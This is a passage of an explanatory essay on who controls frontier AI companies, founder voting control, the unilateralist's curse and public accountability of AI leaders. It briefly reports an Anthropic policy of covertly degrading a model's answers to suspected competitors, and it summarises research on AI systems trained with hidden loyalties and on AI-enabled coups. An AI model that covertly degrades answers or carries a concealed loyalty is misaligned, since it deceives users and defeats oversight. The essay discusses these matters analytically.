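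Contracts impose some of the limits on Anthropic's leaders. Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent. Most of Amazon's and Google's stock in Anthropic carries no votes, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, but Anthropic needs its partners' chips and credit, so it has to take their wishes into account. Other contracts strengthen the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two charities have irrevocably assigned him the votes on Anthropic shares they own.

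### OpenAI's foundation

The same question about the other developers gives the following answers.

| Developer | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can remove those people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, for a majority of the seats |
| OpenAI | The board of OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors |
| Meta | The board | Mark Zuckerberg |
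| Google | Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree |
| SpaceX | The board | Elon Musk |
| Alibaba | The board | Shareholders, but a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors |

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Later share sales dilute all these holdings but don't affect the foundation's main power, which is to appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group.

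OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, before the restructuring could go ahead. Under the commitments they obtained, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety and security committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board but not sit on it. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

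These commitments are stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance interests, but the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's weakens them. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. In a vote to remove the company's board, they would have been voting on their own seats. To reduce this overlap, the attorneys general required that within a year at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, hold no seat on the company's board. Two directors can question the others' decisions but can't outvote them.

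Altman received no shares in the restructuring. He depends on the support of directors, staff and investors, and has no block of votes to protect him if he loses it. Formally, he is easier to dismiss than Zuckerberg or Musk. But when OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, pressure from staff and investors helped return him to the job within days.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The three listed American companies rely on dual-class stock, in which one class of shares carries more votes than another. Meta's Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares. At the time of Meta's 2025 shareholder meeting, he owned between 13% and 14% of the company and had about 61% of the votes. If 13.6 of every 100 shares are his and carry ten votes each, and the rest carry one each, he has 136 of the 222.4 votes.

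Under such a structure, a founder must keep slightly more than an eleventh of the company, about 9%, to outvote everyone else. Anthropic's Class F share removes this requirement, so its founders can give their wealth away without giving up control.

Shareholders have repeatedly asked Meta to adopt one vote per share. In several years most outside votes favored the proposal, but Zuckerberg used his own shares to defeat it each time. He can elect the whole board, so a director who wanted to replace him would need his permission or would have to act before the next election. He still has to pay attention to investors because they can sell their shares. In 2022 Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value while the company spent heavily on virtual reality. That November, a few weeks after an investment firm published a letter urging cuts, Zuckerberg dismissed 11,000 employees. But Meta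 kept spending on virtual reality, and the division responsible has lost more than $70 billion since late 2020.

Alphabet has a third class of shares with no votes, which lets it pay employees in stock without reducing its founders' voting power. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, left their executive posts in 2019 but remain directors. Together they have a little over half of the votes, though neither has a majority alone. Sundar Pichai, who runs the company, has a negligible share. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Page and Brin therefore have formal control over Gemini without holding management roles, though Brin has returned to work on the models.

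Musk has the most control over his company of the American leaders. Before SpaceX bought xAI, he held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes, according to news reports based on regulatory filings. The merger and the stock-market listing in June 2026 changed those figures, but before the listing SpaceX adopted a dual-class structure that gave him shares with extra votes. No trust or foundation limits his control of the board. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, with a legal commitment to the public good much like Anthropic's. Shareholders with enough votes can remove such a commitment, and xAI had given up its benefit status by May 2024.

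### Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Chinese state

Alibaba's structure, like Anthropic's trust, separates votes from control. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of current and former senior managers who elect its new members, has the right to nominate a simple majority of the board. Shareholders vote on its candidates, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint somebody else until the next annual meeting. Removing this right from the company's articles takes 95% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting. Managers who own a small part of the stock can therefore keep choosing most of the people who supervise them. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, are meant to come from outside the company.

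DeepSeek's ownership is simpler. Chinese corporate records from early 2025 showed that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held about 84% of the company, directly and through partnerships he controlled. He therefore didn't need special shares to control it.

None of these holdings protects an owner from the Chinese state. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the previous month. He largely withdrew from public life, and in 2023 he gave up control of Ant. The state can also act from inside a company. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and obtained one of the three seats on its board. The other two directors can outvote the investor's director, but they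 know that this director represents the state. In China, the state's power to remove a chief executive does not depend on how many shares it owns.

### The arguments over founder control

The main argument for supervoting shares is that they let founders turn down profit. Suppose a developer holds back a model for six months because its test results are bad. Revenue falls short, the share price drops, and an activist fund buys stock and proposes its own directors. The fund might win at a company with one vote per share, but at Anthropic it could win neither the trust's seats nor the others as long as the founders voted together. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were intended to insulate Amodei and his colleagues from this kind of outside pressure. Page and Brin made a similar argument for Google's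 share structure in 2004, telling prospective investors that it would help managers take a long view.

Investors also know what they are buying. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock in its filing that their votes would seldom change any result, and people bought more than a billion shares anyway. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company also asked its existing shareholders to approve the change. The warning and the request for approval are a good answer to an investor who complains later, but they don't help people who own no shares and will live with the company's products.

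The case against founder control is that nobody outside the company can correct a founder whose judgement fails. A founder with a small stake also loses little money from a mistake. If a decision destroyed $1 billion of Anthropic's value, the seven founders would lose about $100 million between them today, but only about $2 million if each had given away 98% of their stock. Critics of dual-class shares find such small exposure alarming. In Anthropic's case it could also be somewhat reassuring, because founders who own little of the company gain little by putting its profits ahead of the public. Giving away stock would not, however, reduce their ambition, their concern for their reputations or their wish to beat their rivals.

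Research on dual-class companies gives some support to both sides. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has compiled data on American stock-market listings since 1980. Lichtenberg reported Ritter's finding that, in the three years after listing, dual-class technology companies outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points, while those with one class of share lagged by 2.4. Founder control evidently does not ruin young technology companies, but the better returns may reflect which companies could demand the structure, since investors are more willing to accept weak voting rights from a founder whose business already looks exceptional. Such structures have also become more common, with 41% of companies that went public in 2025 having more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

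Studies that cover older companies are less favourable. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) examined American dual-class companies between 1995 and 2002 and found that a company's value tended to rise with the insiders' share of its profits and fall with their share of its votes. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that where the gap between insiders' votes and ownership was wider, chief executives received more pay and managers more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones and found that the dual-class companies started with a higher valuation but lost that advantage over time.

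The gap at Anthropic, 10% of the stock against more than half of the votes, is already wide by the standards of these studies, and the founders' pledges will widen it. But the findings apply only partly to AI developers, because the studies measure value to shareholders, and founder control there is supposed to let the company sacrifice some of that value for safety. A study of share prices would count a costly but wise delay as bad governance and would miss the harm from a reckless release that made money.

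It isn't clear that shareholders would be more cautious than founders. Most funds buy AI stocks for growth, and a board that answered to them might release models sooner. Founder control is most dangerous when the founder is dishonest, in failing health or obsessed with an idea that no longer makes sense, and any sensible owner would want a change. In those cases the interests of shareholders and the public mostly coincide, but at Meta or SpaceX neither group has the votes to force a change.

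A trust or a foundation could in principle deal with such cases without giving investors the final say. But its members are also hard to remove, which helps them stand up to a founder but can also keep them in place for a long time when they are wrong. Unilever discovered how hard it is to remove such members after it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. A dispute over the brand's politics led seven American states to sell almost $1 billion of pension-fund investments in Unilever. A critic told Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much they damaged the parent company.

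Many institutional investors favour a sunset clause, which turns extra-vote shares into ordinary ones after a fixed period, often seven years. A time limit is consistent with evidence that the benefits of founder control fade with time. Anthropic's clause depends instead on founders leaving, and several are young enough to stay for decades.

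## Whether it is safer to have few developers or many

Suppose a founder whom nobody can outvote makes a bad decision about a dangerous model. If the company is one of fifty, rivals can expose the mistake and customers can go elsewhere. But the other forty-nine could make similar mistakes. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about which effect is larger.

### Regulation and agreement among a few companies

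People who want to regulate frontier AI have a practical reason to prefer few developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes huge data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips. International rules could therefore focus on the five to ten largest companies. Belfield compared the chip supply chain with the nuclear one, where each sensitive good under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Governments could let a company acquire large numbers of chips only if it reported its training runs and accepted inspections.

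Belfield acknowledged that the scheme works only as long as leading models need enormous amounts of compute. The usual trigger for extra scrutiny was a training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of that. A regulator that watched only the largest training runs could miss models close behind the frontier.

A small number of companies can also agree more easily to slow down. Five developers form 10 pairs of rivals who must trust each other not to cheat, while fifty form 1,225. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that in September 2026 the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Fifty chief executives would probably have struggled to take a common position. President Trump responded to the call by saying there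 was "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

The leaders did not slow down on their own. A company that stops alone loses customers to the others, a private agreement among competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law, and no agreement among American companies binds Chinese ones. Some members of Congress have proposed a law that would set the pace for every American developer. It would address the first two obstacles but not Chinese competition.

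### The unilateralist's curse

A mathematical argument for having few developers comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagined several agents who can each take some step alone, and who want to do so only if it would benefit everyone. None of them knows the step's true value, so each relies on an estimate that contains some error. If the step is in fact harmful, most of the agents may see that and hold back. But it takes only one to act, so the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. Similarly, the winner of an auction often overpays because the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

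Let *p* be the chance that any one developer mistakes a dangerous system for a safe one and releases it, and let *n* be the number of developers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one releases the system is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5%, this comes to 23% for five developers and 92% for fifty. Nobody in the example is greedy or reckless.

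The chance *p* that an agent misjudges a system depends on how bad the system is. Bostrom and colleagues drew the agents' errors from a bell curve. If the true value of releasing the system is one standard deviation below zero, each agent has about a 16% chance of misjudging it, and with four agents a mistaken release is about as likely as not. A 5% chance corresponds to a true value about 1.6 standard deviations below zero. Almost no one would misjudge an obviously disastrous system, so the curse is strongest where the harm is moderate or hard to see.

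By the same arithmetic, having many developers is an advantage when a system is beneficial. If each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly holding the system back, the public goes without it 5% of the time when there is one developer, but almost never when there are five independent ones. The next table adds a case in which developers may release a system only if more than half of them agree.

| Number of developers | Chance of releasing a harmful system if each can act alone | Chance of releasing it if a majority must agree | Chance that all withhold a beneficial system |
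|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 50 | 92% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Five developers who vote are much safer in this model than one who decides alone. A larger number is dangerous when each developer can release a system over the objections of the rest. Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommended ways to limit that power, such as sharing evidence before deciding, or voting. Agents who can't communicate could each demand a larger margin of safety. Under the paper's assumptions, each of two agents should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and each of four agents should require one standard deviation.

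Large groups have sometimes managed such restraint. In 1974 many American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its risks. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. They had far less money at stake than AI developers do, and no investors expecting a product.

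Requiring every developer's consent creates the opposite problem. If a good safety agreement takes effect only when all developers sign, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the agreement fails 23% of the time with five developers and 92% of the time with fifty. This supports the view that a few companies can agree more easily, though a treaty or law that doesn't need unanimous consent avoids the problem.

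### Why developers' errors are not independent

Real AI developers recruit from one another, read the same research and use similar safety tests. If all five relied on one flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance of a dangerous release would be 5% however many developers there were. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also remove the benefit of voting, because a majority would approve the dangerous system 5% of the time instead of 0.1%.

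Competition can change *p*. A developer that expects a rival to release a similar system next month has an incentive to believe its own is safe enough. If such pressure raised each developer's chance of error from 5% to 10%, the risk with five developers would rise from 23% to 41%. A developer could also learn from its rivals' caution, since four competitors that have all held back may have found a risk it missed. But companies seldom announce that they have decided not to release a system.

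A sole developer would have no competitors to race, but also no peers to question its judgement. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous system, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of them released it. For a single decision, a sole developer would therefore be safer as long as its own chance of error was below 23%, which is a wide margin. But if it faced fifty dangerous systems, with an independent 5% chance of error each time, it would have a 92% chance of releasing at least one.

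*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the argument's usual lesson. Bostrom and colleagues had considered a similar objection, that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that was wrong. The philosophers replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that the curse partly offset this. AI companies are under commercial pressure to release products, so their decisions need no such correction. The objection is more persuasive for employees who want to reveal a danger, because loyalty and fear of dismissal already discourage them.

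### What can go wrong when a few companies decide

If most hospitals, banks and government offices used one developer's model, that model would be a single point of failure, because a hidden flaw would affect all of them at once. If they used several good models, some would probably keep working. A developer's staff are also a safeguard, because they can notice a bad decision and refuse to carry it out. That safeguard weakens as AI takes over their work. According to Hashim and colleagues, Anthropic said in September that AI now "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development.

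Companies can also make questionable choices deliberately. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski described an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers when users appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski complained that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make. The reversal shows that outsiders can influence a company, but the researchers could object only because they had learned of the policy.

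Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve it instead of the public. Capture is easier when there are few companies, for the same reason that a safety agreement is. If five companies share the benefit of a weak rule, each has a strong reason to pay for lobbying, whereas if fifty shared it, each would be tempted to let the others pay. The regulator may also depend on those five for expertise and information.

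Such influence had mixed results in 2026. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, set out to discourage AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October the fund had reported no new donations for a quarter, while groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

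The companies had more success with the White House. In September their executives and Trump signed an accord that left audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority would receive reports or impose penalties. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation turned into state policy. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors, which answers part of the criticism, but the commitments remain voluntary.

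Concentration may also narrow the range of values that shape the future. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, examines what happens when the people who gain power hold only a few moral outlooks. Diversity permits moral trade, in which each side gives way on what it cares about less. For example, people who care most about animal suffering and people who care most about wilderness might both get most of what they want. Diversity may also help people notice their own moral errors. But it has drawbacks, and whether they outweigh the benefits depends on whether one actor could do irreversible harm alone, the condition behind the unilateralist's curse. The essay's figures depend heavily on guesses.

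More companies would not necessarily bring more points of view. Many of today's leaders are former colleagues, and fifty companies founded by the same circle might have similar values. A single developer that had to answer to several governments could represent a wider range of views.

### How a small group might seize power

The most extreme fear is that a few people could use AI to take control of a country or the world. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders of an institution could replace its staff with AI systems loyal only to themselves. Someone could train a system with a secret loyalty that testers would find hard to detect, and others might then install it in an army or ministry. Or a few people could have sole access to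 systems good at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

Having few developers makes sole access more likely, though the risk is much lower with several evenly matched companies than with one that is far ahead. No company earns even 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other in capability. She worried that this balance might not last through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI very quickly. A three-month lead matters little if models improve slowly, but it could be decisive if they make years' worth of progress in that time.

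*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. (The match with the result for five developers above is a coincidence.) The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, this scenario adds only about 11 or 12 percentage points to the overall risk.

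The author warned that the ranges are wide and that the numbers mix "gut estimates" with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The numbers are best read as one informed person's ranking of the dangers, and there are no past cases to check them against.

Routes led only by the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The reason given is that such a person would have to get past a government that can see a company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. The usual reply to people who fear AI companies is the same, that a state has courts, police and an army, and a company has none of them. China's treatment of Jack Ma shows how quickly a government can humble a rich founder.

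The reply depends on the government and the company being on opposite sides. In the same estimate, routes in which a head of government takes part make up most of the total. The likeliest two are that an authoritarian state pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, and that the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company. In the second case, the official who should restrain the company would be its partner. Governments and AI companies also cooperate for ordinary, lawful reasons, such as defence contracts, so outsiders might not recognise a dangerous alliance until late.

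Whether fewer developers would be safer depends on which of these two routes is the greater danger. If the main danger is a foreign autocracy, a democracy might want to pool its chips and talent in one strong project. But if one project dominated, an ambitious president would need to win over only that developer, and no equally capable rival could expose or resist the plan. Having several developers under the same government offers some protection against such an alliance, provided the president can't pressure them all at once.

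### Proposals to spread power

Some frontier AI leaders say they share the fear of concentration. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Sam Altman warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears*). "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future", he said. He also feared that AI might escape human control, but thought that people alarmed by this might be too willing to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

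Wheatley thought the last remark alluded to Dario Amodei, who wants governments to have more power over dangerous systems. Amodei has said that the concentration of power makes him uncomfortable too. Altman's warning is sound but limited, and he runs one of the companies it concerns, which keeps its most capable models closed. A few weeks later, Altman backed the call for a slowdown.

Konwinski's remedy is a shared research commons that would give scientists from many universities and companies enough compute, staff and access to leading models to work at the frontier. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He models it on the early internet, whose designers let anyone build on it without permission. He argues that safety comes from many people finding and correcting mistakes, but he accepts that AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and does not want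 "openness at all costs". He concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It would do little to reduce their lead, but independent scientists could check what the companies claim about their models. Somebody would still have to decide who may use the most dangerous models.

Belfield instead proposed a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. There would be fewer developers, but more governments would have a say, and Belfield thought this could be safer and more legitimate than projects led by large technology companies or single states. If the allies could not refuse an American president, however, the project would bring together the head of government and the leading developers, which is the alliance the Forethought paper warns about.

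Publishing model weights would spread power furthest. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta have argued that American developers should release more open-weight models, partly to avoid losing customers to Chinese rivals. OpenAI released two in 2025, but Anthropic had released none by August 2026. Users who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards. If each of a million users had a one-in-a-million chance of using a model to carry out a mass attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 63%, according to the formula for the unilateralist's curse. The real figure depends on how much the model helps and how good the defences are, but releasing weights can let millions of people make a decision that five companies would otherwise make.

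Defenders need capable models as well. Cotra observed that AI can now find so many flaws in important software that software developers have to use AI to repair them in time. Keeping such a model secret would leave most of them unprepared when an attacker obtained something similar. If the AI developer offers the model as an online service, many people can use it without receiving a copy, and the AI developer can watch for misuse and cut off attackers. This keeps the technology from being limited to a few users, but the AI developer still decides whom to cut off.

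## What public accountability means and whether private leaders owe it

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei on CBS's *60 Minutes*, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*).

Amodei's answer was true, but it leaves the question of accountability open. US Supreme Court justices and the chair of the Federal Reserve are also unelected, and few people conclude that they have no right to their posts. Whether AI leaders owe the public an account depends on what accountability is and what creates a duty to be accountable.

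### What makes a relationship accountable

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England ordered property holders to declare what they owned, and his agents recorded the answers in the Domesday Book. The relationship has since reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to account to them. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that the term had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition that researchers could check against the facts.

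On this definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor (a person or an organisation) and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. A relationship must have all of these parts to count as accountability.

The consequences can be formal or informal. They include fines, dismissal, a veto over the actor's decisions, and a ruined reputation, which the European commissioner Edith Cresson suffered after allegations of nepotism. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman usually cannot punish a government agency, but parliament can read the ombudsman's findings and put pressure on the minister. For Bovens, consequences only have to be possible, but if they are not, the actor is just supplying information.

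Accountability differs from transparency. Suppose the founder of an AI company holds most of the votes and answers every question from the press fully and truthfully. Her company is transparent, but she is accountable only if she has to answer and could face consequences for a bad answer. Although nobody can remove her, a regulator that could block a release or a court that could fine her would make her accountable for the matters within its power. The press could also hold her accountable to some degree if she cared enough about her reputation.

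Suppose a board dismisses a chief executive, the heaviest penalty a company can impose, only because the share price fell. If the directors questioned him first, he was accountable to them for the owners' money. If they gave him no hearing, they exercised control over him but did not hold him accountable. Bovens treats control as broader than accountability because it includes orders and financial incentives, which direct people's conduct without requiring them to explain it. Whether or not he got a hearing, no one judged how he had treated the public, and the price might have fallen because he held back a dangerous model.

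Responsibility differs from accountability because a leader can take a duty seriously with nobody checking. But competition makes it harder for business leaders to act on their conscience. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from the company that month, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". A forum gives outsiders a chance to notice when such pressure has overridden a leader's good intentions.

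Legitimacy concerns whether someone is entitled to hold power. A judge with life tenure has a legitimate office but answers to few people for particular rulings. Elections give people power and also let voters take it away, so legitimacy and accountability are easy to confuse. Cooper's question was about legitimacy. A better question about accountability would have been who could make Amodei explain a decision, and what they could do if they rejected the explanation.

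### Who is entitled to an account

Political scientists disagree about who may demand an account from powerful people. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes two answers. Under the delegation model, powerful people answer to those who entrusted them with power. Under the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect.

In a democracy, the people who delegate power and the people affected by it are largely the same, because voters choose the government and live under its laws. Elsewhere the two groups can differ greatly. Governments created and fund the World Bank, so its officials answer to finance ministers if accountability follows delegation, whereas the participation view makes them answerable to the poor people whose villages a Bank-funded dam might flood. Critics who call the Bank unaccountable and officials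 who reply that governments supervise them closely can therefore both be right.

Grant and Keohane noted that multinational companies generally acquired their power without anyone's authorisation, and warned that people who look for accountability only where someone has delegated power will overlook such cases. People make the same mistake when they argue about AI companies. Altman and Amodei answer to the investors who gave them money and the directors who gave them their posts, but the public delegated nothing to them.

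They also listed seven mechanisms that make organisations and officials answer for what they do. The last column of this table applies them to the leaders of American AI developers in early December 2026.

| Mechanism | Who judges | Reach over AI leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Alphabet's board can dismiss Sundar Pichai, but Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg can elect the directors who would have to dismiss them |
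| Supervisory | A separate body that oversees the organisation | Two state attorneys general watch over OpenAI's foundation, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's board |
| Fiscal | Funders | Google can tie some of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets |
| Legal | Courts | Leaders must obey the law, but few laws deal with frontier models |
| Market | Investors and customers | They can sell their shares or change supplier |
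| Peer | Comparable organisations | Rival developers can criticise a company or refuse to work with it |
| Public reputational | Peers and the general public | Critics can damage a leader's name but seldom threaten the leader's job |

All seven mechanisms apply to AI leaders to some extent, so these leaders do face some accountability. But people with a financial interest in the company control most of the mechanisms with the heaviest penalties. Investors and funders have more reason to punish a leader for missing a revenue target than for putting strangers at risk. Grant and Keohane saw little reason to expect stockholders to object when a firm gains at outsiders' expense. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are meant to fill this gap, but no member of the public can remove the people who run them.

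Outsiders hold companies accountable mainly by threatening their reputations. This can work even where a company has broken no law, as Nike learned in the 1990s when activists attacked it over conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Complex accountability and power in global governance*, Keohane (2008) advised multinational companies to build lasting links with advocacy groups to hear such complaints early. Grant and Keohane expected companies with well-known consumer brands to be the most vulnerable. By that reasoning, a boycott would threaten OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, more than a developer that sells mainly to other businesses.

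Reputation is also an unreliable way to hold companies accountable. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink an old oil installation, the Brent Spar, claiming that the installation held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign did Shell great damage before Greenpeace admitted that its figure was much too high. Campaigners who accuse an AI company can be wrong too, and they answer to hardly anyone except their donors.

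Any forum must also decide whom to question. Researchers, safety testers, lawyers and executives all contribute to a decision to release a model, and an outsider can rarely tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A court can avoid it by holding the whole company liable, but then shareholders bear the fine, and the person who overruled the safety team may lose nothing. Making the chief executive answer for everything is simple but sometimes unfair. Bovens thought it morally better to judge each person by their own part, which requires records of who decided what. In a company where one founder has the last word, making that founder answer for everything is less unfair.

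### The argument that AI leaders owe the public an account

The argument for a public duty has four premises:

1. AI leaders make decisions that seriously affect people outside their companies.
2. Those people cannot refuse the effects.
3. Power over others that they cannot check wrongs them, even when the holder uses it well.
4. Existing mechanisms do not give outsiders an adequate check on AI leaders.

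If all four are true, AI leaders owe the public an account of how they use their power, given to a body that can act on it.

Much of the support for the claim about serious effects comes from the leaders themselves. In October 2026, explaining why OpenAI takes a looser approach to safeguards than Anthropic, Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice. Altman's view may be right, and a developer with stricter safeguards also chooses for other people, since it denies them uses they might want. This strengthens the claim, because wherever leaders set the balance, they set it for the rest of the world.

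People can decline to use ChatGPT and still be affected by AI. Their employer may replace staff with it, or criminals may use it to attack a hospital where they need treatment. The worst harms that AI developers warn about would fall on customers and non-customers alike, whereas a restaurant with poor hygiene mostly harms people who chose to eat there.

The idea that unchecked power is itself a wrong comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues, against one common view of freedom, that a slave is unfree even if his kind master never interferes with him. The master could still interfere at any moment, for any reason, and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit calls this capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices domination, and he holds that people are free only if nobody has it over them. However kind the master is, only some power to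 contest and constrain what he does would end the domination. If Pettit is right, a founder cannot fulfill the duty to answer to the public just by having a good character.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's and Pettit's tests to six ways of governing AI. Frontier developers' voluntary safety commitments failed both. The developers wrote the commitments, judged their own compliance and could revise them alone. When Anthropic changed its main safety policy in May 2025, in ways some observers thought weakened it, no outside body could require the company to justify the change. By contrast, American regulation of medical devices that use AI scored "strong" on accountability. Makers of those devices must submit evidence before selling them, advisory committees can question that evidence, and the regulator can order a recall. Private companies can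 evidently operate under a duty to answer to outside bodies. Rost designed the framework and assigned every rating, so another assessor might score the cases differently. The paper also assesses the commitments in isolation, while AI leaders face courts and markets too.

Pettit's idea fits some of the power of AI companies better than the rest. He was concerned with one agent deliberately interfering in another's choices. A developer that cuts off a customer, or secretly worsens the answers it gives to some users, has that sort of power. A developer that might cause an accident exposes people to risk, which is different. The case for requiring developers to account for such risks rests on the more familiar principle that those who endanger others for their own purposes should have to justify it. That principle already applies to the owners of chemical plants and nuclear reactors.

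Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, extended the worry about unchecked power to business. In *Private Government* (2017) she argued that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience, so workplaces have governments. Such a government is private when those in charge treat their decisions as none of the workers' business. She answered the objection that workers can resign by pointing out that Mussolini was still a dictator although Italians could emigrate. Her argument applies most directly to the employees of AI companies and less to users, for whom the companies write rules and whose accounts they can close. It does not apply to a farmer who has no dealings with any AI company, whose claim to accountability has to rest on the argument from risk.

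Grant and Keohane raised a difficulty for any appeal to "everyone affected". If being affected by a decision gave people a right to take part in it, every driver who buys petrol could claim a seat at meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the public to vote on the release of models, but it is less serious for a duty to explain, because Bovens separates accountability, which mostly looks back at what someone did, from participation in the decision. A driver with no seat at OPEC could still reasonably want a court to hear evidence of price-fixing.

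Even a duty to explain must be owed to someone, and no institution represents everyone AI affects. Congress is the obvious forum for American developers, but it represents only about 4% of the world's people. Grant and Keohane warned that democratic governments can be biased against foreigners because they are accountable to their own citizens. An AI leader could be fully accountable in Washington while people in India or Nigeria had no say.

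### The case for leaving the task to owners, customers and courts

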